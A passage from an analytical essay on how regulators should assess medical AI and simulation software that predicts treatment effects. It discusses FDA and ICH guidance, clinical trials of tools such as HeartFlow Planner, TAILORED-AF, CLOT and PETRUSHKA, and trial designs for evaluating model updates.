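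A map that passes still describes only the network. For Artera's prostate test, the map might show that the score depends on the shape of certain glands in the biopsy. It would look the same whether those glands were a sign that the cancer will spread or that it will respond to hormone therapy. Evidence about the response had to come from a randomised trial.

Explanations that assign each input a share of the prediction, commonly *Shapley values*, have the same limit. At the invented hospital, the average patient has a 21.5% risk of death, and the model whose only input is the drug predicts 25% for a patient who got it. The Shapley value for the drug is therefore +3.5 percentage points. This describes the model exactly, even though the drug saves lives.

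Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* experiment on a network by altering parts of it to see how its output changes. The mechanism they study is the network's own, and even complete knowledge of it would not establish what a drug does. Caruana and colleagues could read every term of their later pneumonia model, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that one term was dangerous.

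Explanations are more useful for finding reasons to reject a model. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on how patients were positioned. If a predicted treatment benefit depended on such things, a regulator could reject the model without a trial. Koyun's intervention-blind test can also identify a model that predicts no better with information about the treatment than without it.

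### How the FDA assesses a simulation

The FDA has a detailed procedure for physiological and physical models. It is set out in the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which is final guidance. The procedure builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers whose name stands for verification and validation. *Credibility* here means trust in a model's predictions, based on all the available evidence. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar of the same title, goes through nine steps:

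1. State the *question of interest*, which must be about the real world and not about the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. "Will this metal implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is specific enough.
2. State the *context of use*: what the model simulates, and how its results will be combined with laboratory, animal or clinical data to answer the question.
3. Assess the *model risk*. This depends on how much the answer relies on the model and on how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient.
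4. Choose the evidence to collect.
5. Decide how rigorous it should be. A maker might compare the model with one physical sample, with several, or with enough for a statistical analysis, and higher risk calls for more.
6. Explain in advance why this evidence would be enough, and preferably ask the FDA whether it agrees.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results support using the model for the stated purpose.
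9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the results of the simulation.

*Verification* checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. Engineers look for bugs and measure the error introduced by dividing time and space into small steps, which requires no patient data. *Validation* checks whether the results match real observations. V&V 40 largely assumes that these observations will come from laboratory experiments. The FDA wrote its guidance partly for cases where such experiments are impractical, and the guidance also describes comparisons with data from animals, individual patients and whole populations.

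The maker should also quantify how errors in the inputs affect the result. In a smooth, straight tube, resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the radius. If a scan makes an artery's radius look 10% too small, the calculated resistance will be 52% too high (1 ÷ 0.9⁴ = 1.52), which could mislead the doctor even if the software solves the equations perfectly.

The guidance lists eight categories of evidence, some much stronger than others. They include comparisons with reality, *calibration*, which here means adjusting a model until it fits known data, and *plausibility*, the argument that its equations and assumptions are reasonable. The FDA recommends that every submission include a comparison with reality or other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour, and Pathmanathan's slides list calibration and plausibility among the alternatives. Accepting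 these alternatives may be harmless for a simple model of a metal part, but they would be a poor basis for a treatment-effect claim, since the reasoning behind encainide was plausible too.

The FDA doesn't set a pass mark, and the guidance doesn't cover standalone machine learning. If a network traces the arteries on a scan and equations then calculate the blood flow, the maker should assess the equations under this guidance and the network under the agency's advice on AI. Pathmanathan said in the FDA's webinar (2024) that he hoped for more specific guidance on such hybrids.

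### The equivalent rules for drugs

The FDA's drug reviewers have begun to use the same vocabulary for AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises its seven steps, which start with the question of interest and the context of use. Model risk again combines the model's influence with the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026.

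One of the draft's examples shows why the vocabulary alone is not enough. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use AI to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The FDA considers this high-risk because the model's output alone would determine who is monitored. But whether the earlier data are suitable also depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts the reaction itself, they may be. If it predicts serious harm, the data come from people whom hospital staff were ready to treat, and the model could rate people as low-risk who avoided harm only because they were treated, as in the asthma example.

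*Model-informed drug development* covers a broader range of methods, including calculations like the kidney example. The International Council for Harmonisation adopted *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (M15) on 29 January 2026. The EMA's committee for human medicines had adopted it six days earlier, and the FDA issued it as final guidance in June. M15 recommends that companies verify and validate a model and also assess its *applicability*, meaning whether the conditions it was tested in are close enough to those it will be used in. For treatment-effect claims, this may be the most useful idea in any of the three documents, because a model that passes every test in adults can still make wrong predictions for children.

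| Document | Models it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device guidance | Physics-based and mechanistic models | Final, November 2023 |
| FDA framework for AI in drug decisions | AI that produces evidence about a drug | Draft, January 2025 |
| ICH M15 | Models used in drug development | Final, January 2026 |

If a company sold doctors software that had learned from hospital records which patients benefit from a drug, none of the three documents would cover it. The device guidance excludes standalone machine learning, and the other two concern evidence that drug companies submit about their products. The FDA would review the software as an AI device and judge it mainly by its accuracy.

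### HeartFlow's Planner

A cardiologist can open a narrowed coronary artery with a stent, a small mesh tube. To judge how serious a narrowing is, cardiologists measure *fractional flow reserve* (FFR), the blood pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, while drugs keep blood flow at its maximum. A healthy artery has an FFR close to 1, and doctors commonly consider stenting at 0.80 or below. Measuring FFR requires threading a wire into the artery, but HeartFlow's software estimates it by building a three-dimensional model of the arteries from a CT scan and calculating the flow. Its Planner feature lets a doctor widen the artery on the screen, then uses the physics of blood flow to predict the FFR after that intervention.

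#### The basis for clearance

The FDA cleared Planner on 15 August 2019 through the 510(k) route, with an earlier version of HeartFlow's software as the predicate. According to the public summary, which Innolitics reproduces, Planner uses a faster, simplified solver. HeartFlow made various changes to the model arteries and showed that this solver's results were equivalent to those of its existing solver. The company submitted no new clinical data and argued that the data behind an earlier version still applied.

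The new test was what the later guidance calls verification, as it showed that a quick calculation agreed with a slow one. The two solvers could agree and both be wrong about how a real artery behaves after stenting. The earlier clinical data supported calculating FFR in arteries as they were on the scan, but the summary mentions no comparison with stented arteries.

The indications for use did not change either. Under them, the software supports the "functional evaluation of coronary artery disease", and doctors should also consider symptoms, history and other tests. The company made a bolder claim in its announcement. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HeartFlow announces FDA Clearance for HeartFlow Planner* (2019) describes a tool that cardiologists can use to "explore treatment strategies" before a procedure.

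#### The P3 study

Later studies made the missing comparison. *Predicting the Physiological Effect of Revascularization in Serially Diseased Coronary Arteries* was an early test of a planning tool in 13 patients who had two narrowings in a row. Predicted and measured FFR correlated at 0.75, with large errors in a few cases. The P3 study, *Clinical Validation of a Virtual Planner for Coronary Interventions* (Sonck, Nagumo and colleagues, 2022), then tested Planner at five centres in five countries and analysed 123 arteries in 120 patients. The researchers measured FFR with a wire before and after stenting, and placed the virtual stent where the real one had gone, without seeing the measurements.

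| | Predicted | Measured | Average difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFR after stenting | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.15 |
| Gain in FFR | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.26 to 0.26 |

P3 came unusually close to observing a treatment's effect in individuals. A narrowed artery doesn't open by itself in an hour, so the pressure just before stenting is a good estimate of what it would have been without the stent. Holland described this approach using the example of a light switch. It works here because pressure, unlike death, can be measured in the same patient before and after treatment.

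Planner's predictions agree well with the measured values on average, but doctors use it for one patient at a time. The *limits of agreement* are the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences between predicted and measured values. If Planner predicts 0.86, the measured value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 1. Sonck and colleagues call the tool accurate and precise, which is fair for the average but overstates how well it predicts an individual patient's result.

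Measured FFR after stenting had a standard deviation of 0.06, so predicting the average, 0.88, for every artery would have given errors with the same standard deviation. Planner's errors had a standard deviation of 0.07. For the gain in FFR, predicting the average every time would have given errors with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.13 for Planner. Planner was also right 83% of the time about whether FFR would end up at 0.80 or below. Only about 12% of patients ended up in that range, so predicting that nobody would was right about 88% of the time.

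This comparison is not quite fair. Nobody knew the average in advance, the figures are rounded, and the stents worked well in nearly everyone, which left little variation to predict. More importantly, Planner is mainly meant to compare plans for where to put a stent, which the trivial forecast can't do. But P3 did not test whether Planner can do this, because doctors tried only one plan in each artery. Researchers could test it by measuring FFR after each of several stents in the same artery, or by randomising patients between plans.

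P3 also excluded patients with severely calcified arteries, narrowings at a branch and several other complications, and the cardiologists used detailed imaging to place the stents as well as possible, so the predictions may be less accurate in ordinary practice. But *Virtual Stenting Based on Fractional Flow Reserve Derived from Computed Tomography*, a retrospective study, reports limits of only −0.07 to 0.07 for blinded predictions, so smaller errors may be possible.

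#### From blood pressure to patients

Sonck and colleagues did not set out to show that stenting helped patients. All the patients in the analysis received a stent, and the study was too small to link FFR with later heart problems. About 15% of patients had major cardiac events, mostly heart attacks around the time of the procedure. Neither predicted nor measured FFR after stenting forecast which patients would have these events.

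Improving the pressure in an artery does not guarantee that the patient feels better. In ORBITA, a British trial published in 2017, 200 people with a severe narrowing had either a stent or a sham procedure. Stents raised average FFR from 0.69 to 0.90, but exercise time improved by only 17 seconds more than with the sham, a difference that chance could explain. ORBITA-2, published in 2023, however, found that stents relieved angina in people who had stopped taking drugs for it. The effect on patients therefore needs separate evidence, even when the effect on pressure is beyond dispute.

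Results from a larger trial, P4, came out in November 2026. Its registry entry, Veeva's *Precise Procedural and PCI Plan (P4)*, describes 1,000 participants randomised to stenting guided by either CT or an ultrasound probe inside the artery. Doctors in the CT group were to use Planner before and during the procedure, according to *The Role of Multimodality Imaging (CT & MR) as a Guide*. Within a year, the treated artery caused a serious problem in 4.1% of the CT group and 4.6% of the ultrasound group.

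In P4, CT guidance was no worse than ultrasound guidance, by a lenient standard. Cademartiri (2026), in *A Closer Look at the P4 Trial and CCTA-Guided PCI*, points out that the trial's margin allowed a rate up to 4.5 percentage points higher with CT guidance, which is almost as large as the rate in the ultrasound group. He adds that nobody tested whether calculating FFR improved on planning from the CT images alone. A trial could test this by giving all the doctors the CT images and only half of them Planner. P4 also does not show which patients need a stent, because it compared two ways of guiding one.

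### A simulator in place of animals

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, shows how far a regulator will trust a mechanistic model for a narrow purpose. People with type 1 diabetes cannot make enough insulin. An *artificial pancreas* measures their glucose continuously and uses an algorithm to adjust an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill, so developers used to test new algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

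The simulator replaces the animals with equations that describe how a meal releases glucose into the blood, how the liver adds more, how injected insulin is absorbed and how the body's tissues use both. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), who differ in traits such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin. A developer can connect an algorithm to each patient and see whether the patient's glucose goes too high or too low.

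In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms, but not for trials in people. Developers could go from the simulator to small, closely supervised human studies. If the equations were wrong, staff would see a patient's glucose falling and could step in.

The mechanism was incomplete. A 2013 update improved the simulation of low blood glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises it, and a later version let insulin sensitivity vary over the day. The FDA's decision was still reasonable, because the alternative was testing on animals, whose metabolism also differs from a patient's. If a company used the same equations to tell a patient at home how much insulin to inject, the model would have far more influence over treatment, and nobody would be there to intervene.

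### Should regulators require a known mechanism?

There is a good case against requiring an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium steadies mood. US law requires drug companies to show in adequate, well-controlled studies that a drug works, but the FDA can approve it without knowing why it works. If a randomised trial shows that patients do better when doctors follow a model, rejecting the model because it is opaque would deprive patients of a proven benefit. The deaths on encainide and flecainide strengthen London's case, because a convincing mechanism made doctors too confident in those drugs.

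The usual reply is that a trial of lithium shows only that it works in people like those who took it, at the doses they took. Predicting its effect in a patient with failing kidneys requires knowing something about how the body handles it. Mechanism matters most when a model extrapolates beyond the trial data, to new doses, new combinations of drugs or patients whom the trial excluded.

That reply applies more often to software than to drugs, because software can make a different prediction for each patient. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of patient, so a trial of 4,000 people would include about four of each kind on average, two on the drug and two off it. Such a trial can check predictions for large groups, but the model's prediction for any one kind of patient is still an extrapolation, even when the trial included that kind, because it depends mostly on the model's assumptions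 about how the characteristics combine.

London's argument is therefore strongest when a company claims no more than its trial measured, for instance that a drug helps patients with a high score more than those with a low one. A regulator has little reason to ask how such a score works if good trials have confirmed the difference. If the company wants to extend the claim to groups of patients that no trial included, it should have to explain why the effect would carry over.

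The explanation must also make predictions that could prove wrong. A maker could fit its model to results from one dose of a drug and predict the result of another, or predict which patients the drug will not affect because they lack its target. The model should also predict the steps in between, such as the drug's concentration and its effect on the diseased tissue, since a model can get the final result right by accident. The evidence on KRAS mutations in bowel cancer was convincing partly because the biology and the trial results agreed. If a model correctly predicts several such results before they are known, regulators can place some trust in it just beyond the conditions in which researchers have tested it.

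## When should a regulator require a prospective trial, and of what?

When existing trials do not cover a claim and the mechanism is uncertain, a regulator can ask the maker for a new trial. The trial could test whether the software's predictions are right, or whether patients do better when their doctors have the software. The two results can differ, because correct predictions don't help patients if doctors ignore them, and a tool with poor predictions might still help patients by prompting doctors to discuss side effects.

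Suppose a company offers software to the invented hospital that correctly predicts the drug's effect and recommends the drug for every severely ill patient. Doctors already give the drug to 400 of the 500 severe patients, so the software can only change the treatment of the other 100. If doctors always follow its advice, this prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, and the hospital's death rate falls from 21.5% to 19.5%. If they follow it for only 25 of those 100 patients, the rate falls only to 21%.

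Researchers would have to randomise about 180 severe patients to the drug or no drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. To have the same chance of detecting the software's effect, they would need about 13,000 patients if doctors always followed its advice, and about 210,000 if doctors followed it one time in four. So the software's predictions may be right even if a trial finds that having the software makes no difference.

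### What each design can show

| Design | What chance decides | Tests predicted treatment effects? | Tests the benefit of having the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Nothing | No | No |
| Randomising use by patient | Whose doctors see the output | Not directly | Yes |
| Randomising use by hospital | Which hospitals have the software, or when they get it | Not directly | Yes |
| Randomising treatment within predicted-benefit groups | Who gets the treatment | Yes, for groups | No |

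*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a shadow deployment at a children's hospital, where a model predicted the length of 1,052 stays over six months without doctors seeing the predictions. A shadow deployment is a good test of how well a model predicts risk under current care, and it can expose faulty data feeds or a change in the mix of patients. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, no formal guidance exists on how to run a shadow deployment.

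A shadow deployment cannot show the effect of acting on the software's output, because nobody acts on it. The invented hospital's records look the same whether its drug saves 20 of every 100 severe patients or only appears to because doctors withhold it from the frail. After a year of shadow deployment, software that predicts a 20-point benefit would look equally good in both cases, even though its advice is worthless if the drug does nothing.

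Sometimes even the recorded outcome is a treatment decision. The model in *The silent trial* detected obstructed kidneys, and the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that this classification depends partly on the surgeon's judgement. A model could do well on such a test by learning which patients surgeons operate on, whether or not the operations help.

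Randomising use of the software changes care. The simplest way is to randomise patients, so that doctors see the output for some and not for others. But the same doctors often treat both groups, and may apply what they learn from the software to patients whose output they cannot see. This makes the groups more alike and hides some of the benefit. A *cluster* trial avoids this by randomising whole hospitals or wards. It must be larger, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. For 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02, that is almost three times as many.

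In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every hospital starts without the software and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. This suits a health service that intends to install the software everywhere. More hospitals have the software in the later months, so the analysis must allow for changes over time, which it can do by comparing hospitals that have switched with those that have not. A simple before-and-after study has no such comparison. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* describes a Danish before-and-after study in which severe complications of bowel cancer surgery fell from 28.0% to 19.1% after a hospital pathway began to use AI risk predictions, but surgical care may have been improving anyway.

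Researchers can test predicted treatment effects by randomising the treatment itself, both among patients with high predicted benefit and among patients with low predicted benefit. This is ethical only while there is real doubt about who benefits. A smaller trial can randomise only the patients for whom the doctor and the software disagree. Doctors record their plan before they see the software's advice, and if the two differ, chance decides which plan the patient gets. At the invented hospital, this trial would leave out 800 of every 1,000 patients if the software advised the drug for severe patients and not for mild ones. It would test whether the software's choices are better than the doctors', and the result would not depend on how often doctors take the advice.

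### TAILORED-AF: the right comparison and the right endpoint

Doctors can treat atrial fibrillation by ablation: they thread a catheter into the heart and burn small areas of tissue that keep the irregular rhythm going. The standard procedure isolates the veins from the lungs. In patients whose fibrillation persists for months, it works only about half the time. Software from the company Volta Medical uses a pattern in the heart's electrical signals to mark further areas to burn.

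The software had an AUC of 0.94 against experts' labels. This shows that it recognises the pattern, but not that burning the marked areas helps patients. *Artificial intelligence for individualized treatment of persistent atrial fibrillation* (Deisenhofer, Albenque and colleagues, 2025) reports the TAILORED-AF trial, which tested whether it helps by randomly assigning 370 patients at 26 centres to the standard procedure alone or with AI-guided ablation of further areas.

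| | With AI-guided ablation | Standard procedure only |
|---|---|---|
| No atrial fibrillation at one year, after one procedure | 88% | 70% |
| No atrial arrhythmia of any kind, after one procedure | 60% | 60% |
| No atrial arrhythmia of any kind, after one or two procedures | 76% | 71% |
| Average procedure time | 178 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Death, stroke or serious treatment-related harm | 4% | 3% |

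The trial clearly met its main endpoint, which an accuracy test could not have shown. But many patients in the AI group no longer had fibrillation and instead had another rhythm problem, usually a more regular fast heartbeat. Deisenhofer and colleagues regard this as progress because doctors can treat the regular kind more easily with a second procedure. But the difference between the groups after one or two procedures could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to show whether patients had fewer strokes or lived longer.

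It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI, because only the AI group had extra ablation. Earlier trials of extra ablation in fixed places mostly failed, which suggests that the choice of place matters. A third group, with the same amount of extra ablation in places that doctors chose themselves, would have tested this directly. Volta Medical funded the trial. Patients and the people who assessed their heart rhythms did not know which procedure each patient had received, but the doctors performing the ablation did.

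### Insulin advice: as good as whose?

An older trial, ADVICE4U, compared specialist doctors with DreaMed Advisor, software that recommends changes to insulin pump settings for people with type 1 diabetes. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. The trial included 108 people aged 10 to 21, with 54 in each group, according to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*. For six months, either the software or the doctors adjusted the doses every three weeks. The NextDREAM Consortium (2020), which ran the trial, announced that glucose control was statistically similar in the two groups.

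ADVICE4U supports the claim that the software can stand in for a diabetes specialist who reviews the doses every three weeks. It doesn't show how the software compares with ordinary care, in which many patients see a specialist far less often, because no group had ordinary care. Nor does it show that the software correctly predicts what each dose change will do. The main measure, the share of time that glucose stayed within a target range, is a *surrogate endpoint*, a substitute for what patients care about, such as avoiding blindness and kidney failure. A trial with 54 people in each group could easily miss a rare but dangerous overdose.

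Other insulin software has had mixed results. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, a trial with 84 participants, weekly advice lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.40 percentage points more than an ordinary dose calculator did (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75). But *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that a system called ABC4D brought no improvement. Participants accepted 79% of its recommended mealtime doses, compared with 94% of those from an ordinary calculator. ABC4D's advice may have been no better, or participants may have rejected advice that would have helped. A regulator should therefore not treat one company's successful trial as evidence for another's product.

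### Accurate alerts that did not help

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 54 randomised trials, found that 74% had results in the AI's favour. Among tools that predict or advise, the less successful ones were often alerts that interrupted clinicians and required a response.

The CLOT trial tested a model that estimates a hospitalised child's risk of a blood clot. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,427 admissions to one US hospital. The model was accurate, with an AUC of 0.80 in the control group. The researchers measured accuracy only in that group because preventing clots in the other would have made correct predictions look wrong. Despite the model's accuracy, clots occurred in 0.9% of admissions with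 the model and 0.7% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

Most of the high-risk children never got the preventive drug. In the group with the model, 974 admissions reached the risk threshold. Nobody did reviews at weekends, so a specialist reviewed only 490 of these, and recommended the drug for 287. The children's own doctors started it in 74, about a quarter of those recommended and 8% of all the high-risk admissions. The trial shows that this way of using the model did not work at this hospital, but it barely tested whether the drug prevents clots in children with high scores. To find that out, researchers would have to randomise the drug among those children.

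Comparing only the patients whose doctors followed the advice can mislead. In CLOT, 9.5% of the children who got the recommended drug developed a clot, compared with 5.4% of high-risk children in the control group. The drug appears to nearly double the risk, but doctors had chosen whom to treat, and the treated children who developed clots had higher predicted risks than the control-group children who did. The same comparison can just as easily make a product look better than it is. *AI-Assisted Chemotherapy Regimen Selection and Its Effects on Clinical Outcomes*, a review of 15 mostly retrospective studies, found that researchers frequently compared patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation with patients whose treatment did not.

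A larger trial of a clot-prevention system had a better result. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care*, the trial covered 19,785 hospital patients and found 46% fewer clots with the system. However, the share of patients who got appropriate prevention did not rise, so it is unclear how the system helped.

Alerts can also do harm. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) studied a pop-up that appeared when a blood test met the standard definition of sudden kidney damage. The pop-up used a simple rule, not machine learning, and had almost no room to be inaccurate. Among 6,030 patients at six hospitals, 21.3% of those with alerts and 20.9% of those without got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days.

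At the two hospitals that did not train doctors, however, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues had planned to analyse each hospital separately and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data. The two hospitals also had just 765 patients between them, so chance may explain some of the difference. The alerts led doctors to order slightly more tests and intravenous fluids, but these changes did not seem to account for the deaths. A regulator should still take the result seriously. If a maker tests its product only in large teaching hospitals, the regulator has little evidence about its effects in the smaller hospitals that may buy it.

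Non-randomised studies alone would have made alerts for acute kidney injury look better than they are. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomised studies reported benefits for patients, while three randomised trials were less favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney damage was less likely to get worse.

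### PETRUSHKA: a benefit that does not confirm the predictions

PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool developed by the University of Oxford, helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant by combining clinical predictions with the patient's preferences, particularly about side effects (University of Oxford, 2026). In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the tool group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% in the usual care group.

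After 24 weeks, patients in the tool group also reported milder depression, with an average score of 7.1 against 9.2 on a 27-point scale. But only 258 of the 540 patients provided this score, and they knew which group they were in. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that psychiatric assessors who did not know patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms. The tool also worked less well in Canada, where the patients were in psychiatric care, than in general practice in Brazil and the UK, possibly because psychiatrists are already good at matching drugs to patients.

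The trial is good evidence that offering PETRUSHKA makes patients more likely to stay on an antidepressant, which matters because many people stop before the drug can help. But it is weak evidence that the tool can predict which drug suits which patient. Doctors in the usual-care group prescribed sertraline to 52% of patients, while those with the tool mostly chose mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. If patients in general find those three drugs easier to tolerate, recommending them to everybody might have worked as well. Patients may also have stayed on their drug because somebody had asked them what they wanted.

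To separate these explanations, researchers could give a third group the same discussion of preferences but a fixed list of drugs. They could also use the tool for every patient and randomly assign each one to the tool's first or third choice. If the predictions are informative, patients on the first choice should do better.

### When to require a trial

Regulators can't demand a randomised trial of every product. Four considerations should decide when they do.

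- *How bad is an error?* The harm from wrong advice includes the harm from withholding a treatment that works. An unsuitable antidepressant may cost a patient some weeks and cause side effects, but doctors can usually change it. A wrong dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can kill an intensive-care patient within hours.
- *How directly does the output determine treatment?* In CLOT, a specialist and then the child's own doctor could reject the model's suggestion. Nobody would have that chance with a system that adjusts a drip by itself. Human review is only a partial safeguard, since doctors who cannot check a prediction may either follow it blindly or ignore it.
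- *Do randomised data already cover the claim?* They do if a past trial compared the same treatments, measured the same outcome, and included patients with both high and low predicted benefit.
- *How far does the model extrapolate?* The case for a trial is stronger if the software recommends something that doctors rarely do, or predicts effects in patients whom earlier trials left out.

These considerations can conflict. Artera's test could lead a man with prostate cancer to go without a useful drug, a serious error. But an old trial had already randomised patients to treatment with or without that drug, with a median follow-up of almost 15 years. A new trial might take as long, so it is more sensible to ask for confirmation in other completed trials. All four considerations favour a new trial for a system like the AI Clinician if hospitals want to use it to set doses in sepsis. A mistake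 could be fatal, the advice is a specific dose, no trial has tested its policy, and few patients in the records got the treatment it recommends. Software that finds blood clots on scans would rarely need a trial, because radiologists can check its findings and there is already good evidence about the treatment.

The maker's claim determines what to randomise. If a maker says that patients do better in hospitals that use its software, it should randomise the use of the software. If it says that a drug will cut a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, randomising the software, as PETRUSHKA did, would not be enough. It should randomise the drug or use a trial that already has. A maker that makes both claims needs both kinds of evidence, but one trial that randomises hospitals can provide them. At some hospitals, doctors would see the predictions and choose treatments freely. At the others,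 doctors would not see the predictions, and patients would be randomly assigned to receive the drug or not.

### The objection from cost and speed

Trials take time, and software changes. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* reviewed 65 trials of prediction tools from 2010 to 2020. The median trial lasted 12 months and had 435 patients, and half took place at a single centre. The delays can be much longer. Volta Medical trained the software for TAILORED-AF on data that it labelled in 2017. It froze the software for the trial in 2020, and the results were published in 2025. Meanwhile, doctors had begun to use pulsed electric fields instead of heat to destroy heart tissue. *Artificial Intelligence–guided Extra-pulmonary Vein Repeat Ablation* (2026) therefore had to examine again whether AI-guided ablation was safe and effective.

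Innolitics argues that a study before launch "measures a snapshot" of one version in one population, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. The consultancy prefers lighter evidence before launch and closer monitoring afterwards. That makes sense for errors that monitoring can detect, such as missed clots on scans, but less sense for treatment effects, because a model can harm patients while its accuracy rises. To replace a trial, monitoring would need some form of randomisation.

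#### Cheaper and longer-lasting trials

Trials of software can be much cheaper than trials of new drugs. CLOT was a *pragmatic* trial, one that tests a treatment or system under ordinary conditions. The hospital's record system randomised each child automatically, and the researchers took outcomes from the records. Enrolment lasted only about 15 months. An ethics board waived individual consent because it considered the risk minimal. The kidney-alert trial had a similar waiver, but the deaths in it are a reason not to assume that an alert is harmless. That trial's safety board did not analyse hospitals separately, so it could easily have missed a problem at two small ones.

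In a *platform* trial, researchers maintain one control group and add or drop treatments as results come in. The British RECOVERY trial tested COVID-19 drugs this way. It began in March 2020 and had shown by June that the steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths among patients who need oxygen. A platform trial of medical AI could add new versions of a product, or rival products, without starting a new trial. It would suit common decisions in large health systems better than decisions about rare diseases.

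The objection also applies mainly to trials that randomise the use of software. When researchers randomise the treatment instead, their results do not depend on any version of a model. If they also keep each patient's scans and test results from before treatment, a maker can run a later version on the same patients and compare its predicted benefits with the observed ones. The data will still become less relevant as treatments change. They also stop being a real test if a maker keeps adjusting its model to do well on them. An independent body could hold the data and run the tests itself.

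#### Which updates keep the evidence valid

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out what a trial that randomised use of an old version can show about a new one. Suppose one group of doctors in the trial got an alert whenever a patient's risk was above a threshold, and another group got no alerts.

1. If the new version is more accurate and has a higher threshold, it alerts doctors only to patients whom the old version also flagged. For these patients, the old results give a minimum for how well they will do, provided that doctors respond at least as well to alerts from a more accurate model. For everyone else, the group without alerts shows what to expect.
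2. If the new version has a lower threshold, it also flags patients for whom no doctor in the trial got an alert. The trial contains no information about how alerts affect them.

That second case quickly becomes a problem. If 5% of patients are newly flagged, their survival could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the highest and lowest possible figures for overall survival are at least 5 percentage points apart, which is more than the effect of many useful systems. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in the same trial, so that a later version is more likely to agree with one of them on each patient. Testing several models also helps check the assumption about accuracy. If two models give the same output for a group of patients, and those patients do worse with the more accurate model, the assumption is false.

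Better accuracy alone does not justify an update. In a simulation by Chen and Oberst, one updated model predicted disease correctly 62.5% of the time and another 47.5%, but survival was about 48% with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate model alerted doctors to the patients whose disease was most obvious, and the alerts did little to help those patients.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes that a trial of an updated model reuse earlier trial results for patients on whom the old and new versions agree. If an update changes the advice for one patient in ten, the maker would mainly need new data on those patients. But the earlier results may not apply if the update changes how much doctors trust the model, because doctors may pay less attention to the same alert from a model that raises many false alarms.

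*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows the range of possible effects by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The method works best when researchers can establish the right answer for every patient in the trial, as they often can for a diagnosis. They cannot do so for a predicted treatment effect, so the method offers little help with the claims that most need a trial.

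The evidence required for an update should also depend on what could go wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses changes that developers make because another AI system has graded the results. For a narrow, low-risk change, they would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored rollout, but they want a prospective evaluation for one that is broad, risky and hard to reverse. A maker of treatment software could put a similar rule in its predetermined change control plan. The plan might let the maker retrain the model freely as long as the advice changed for few patients, but require it to return to the regulator before the software recommended a drug to patients whom no version in the trial would have treated.

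## What should be monitored once the model changes the care it predicts?

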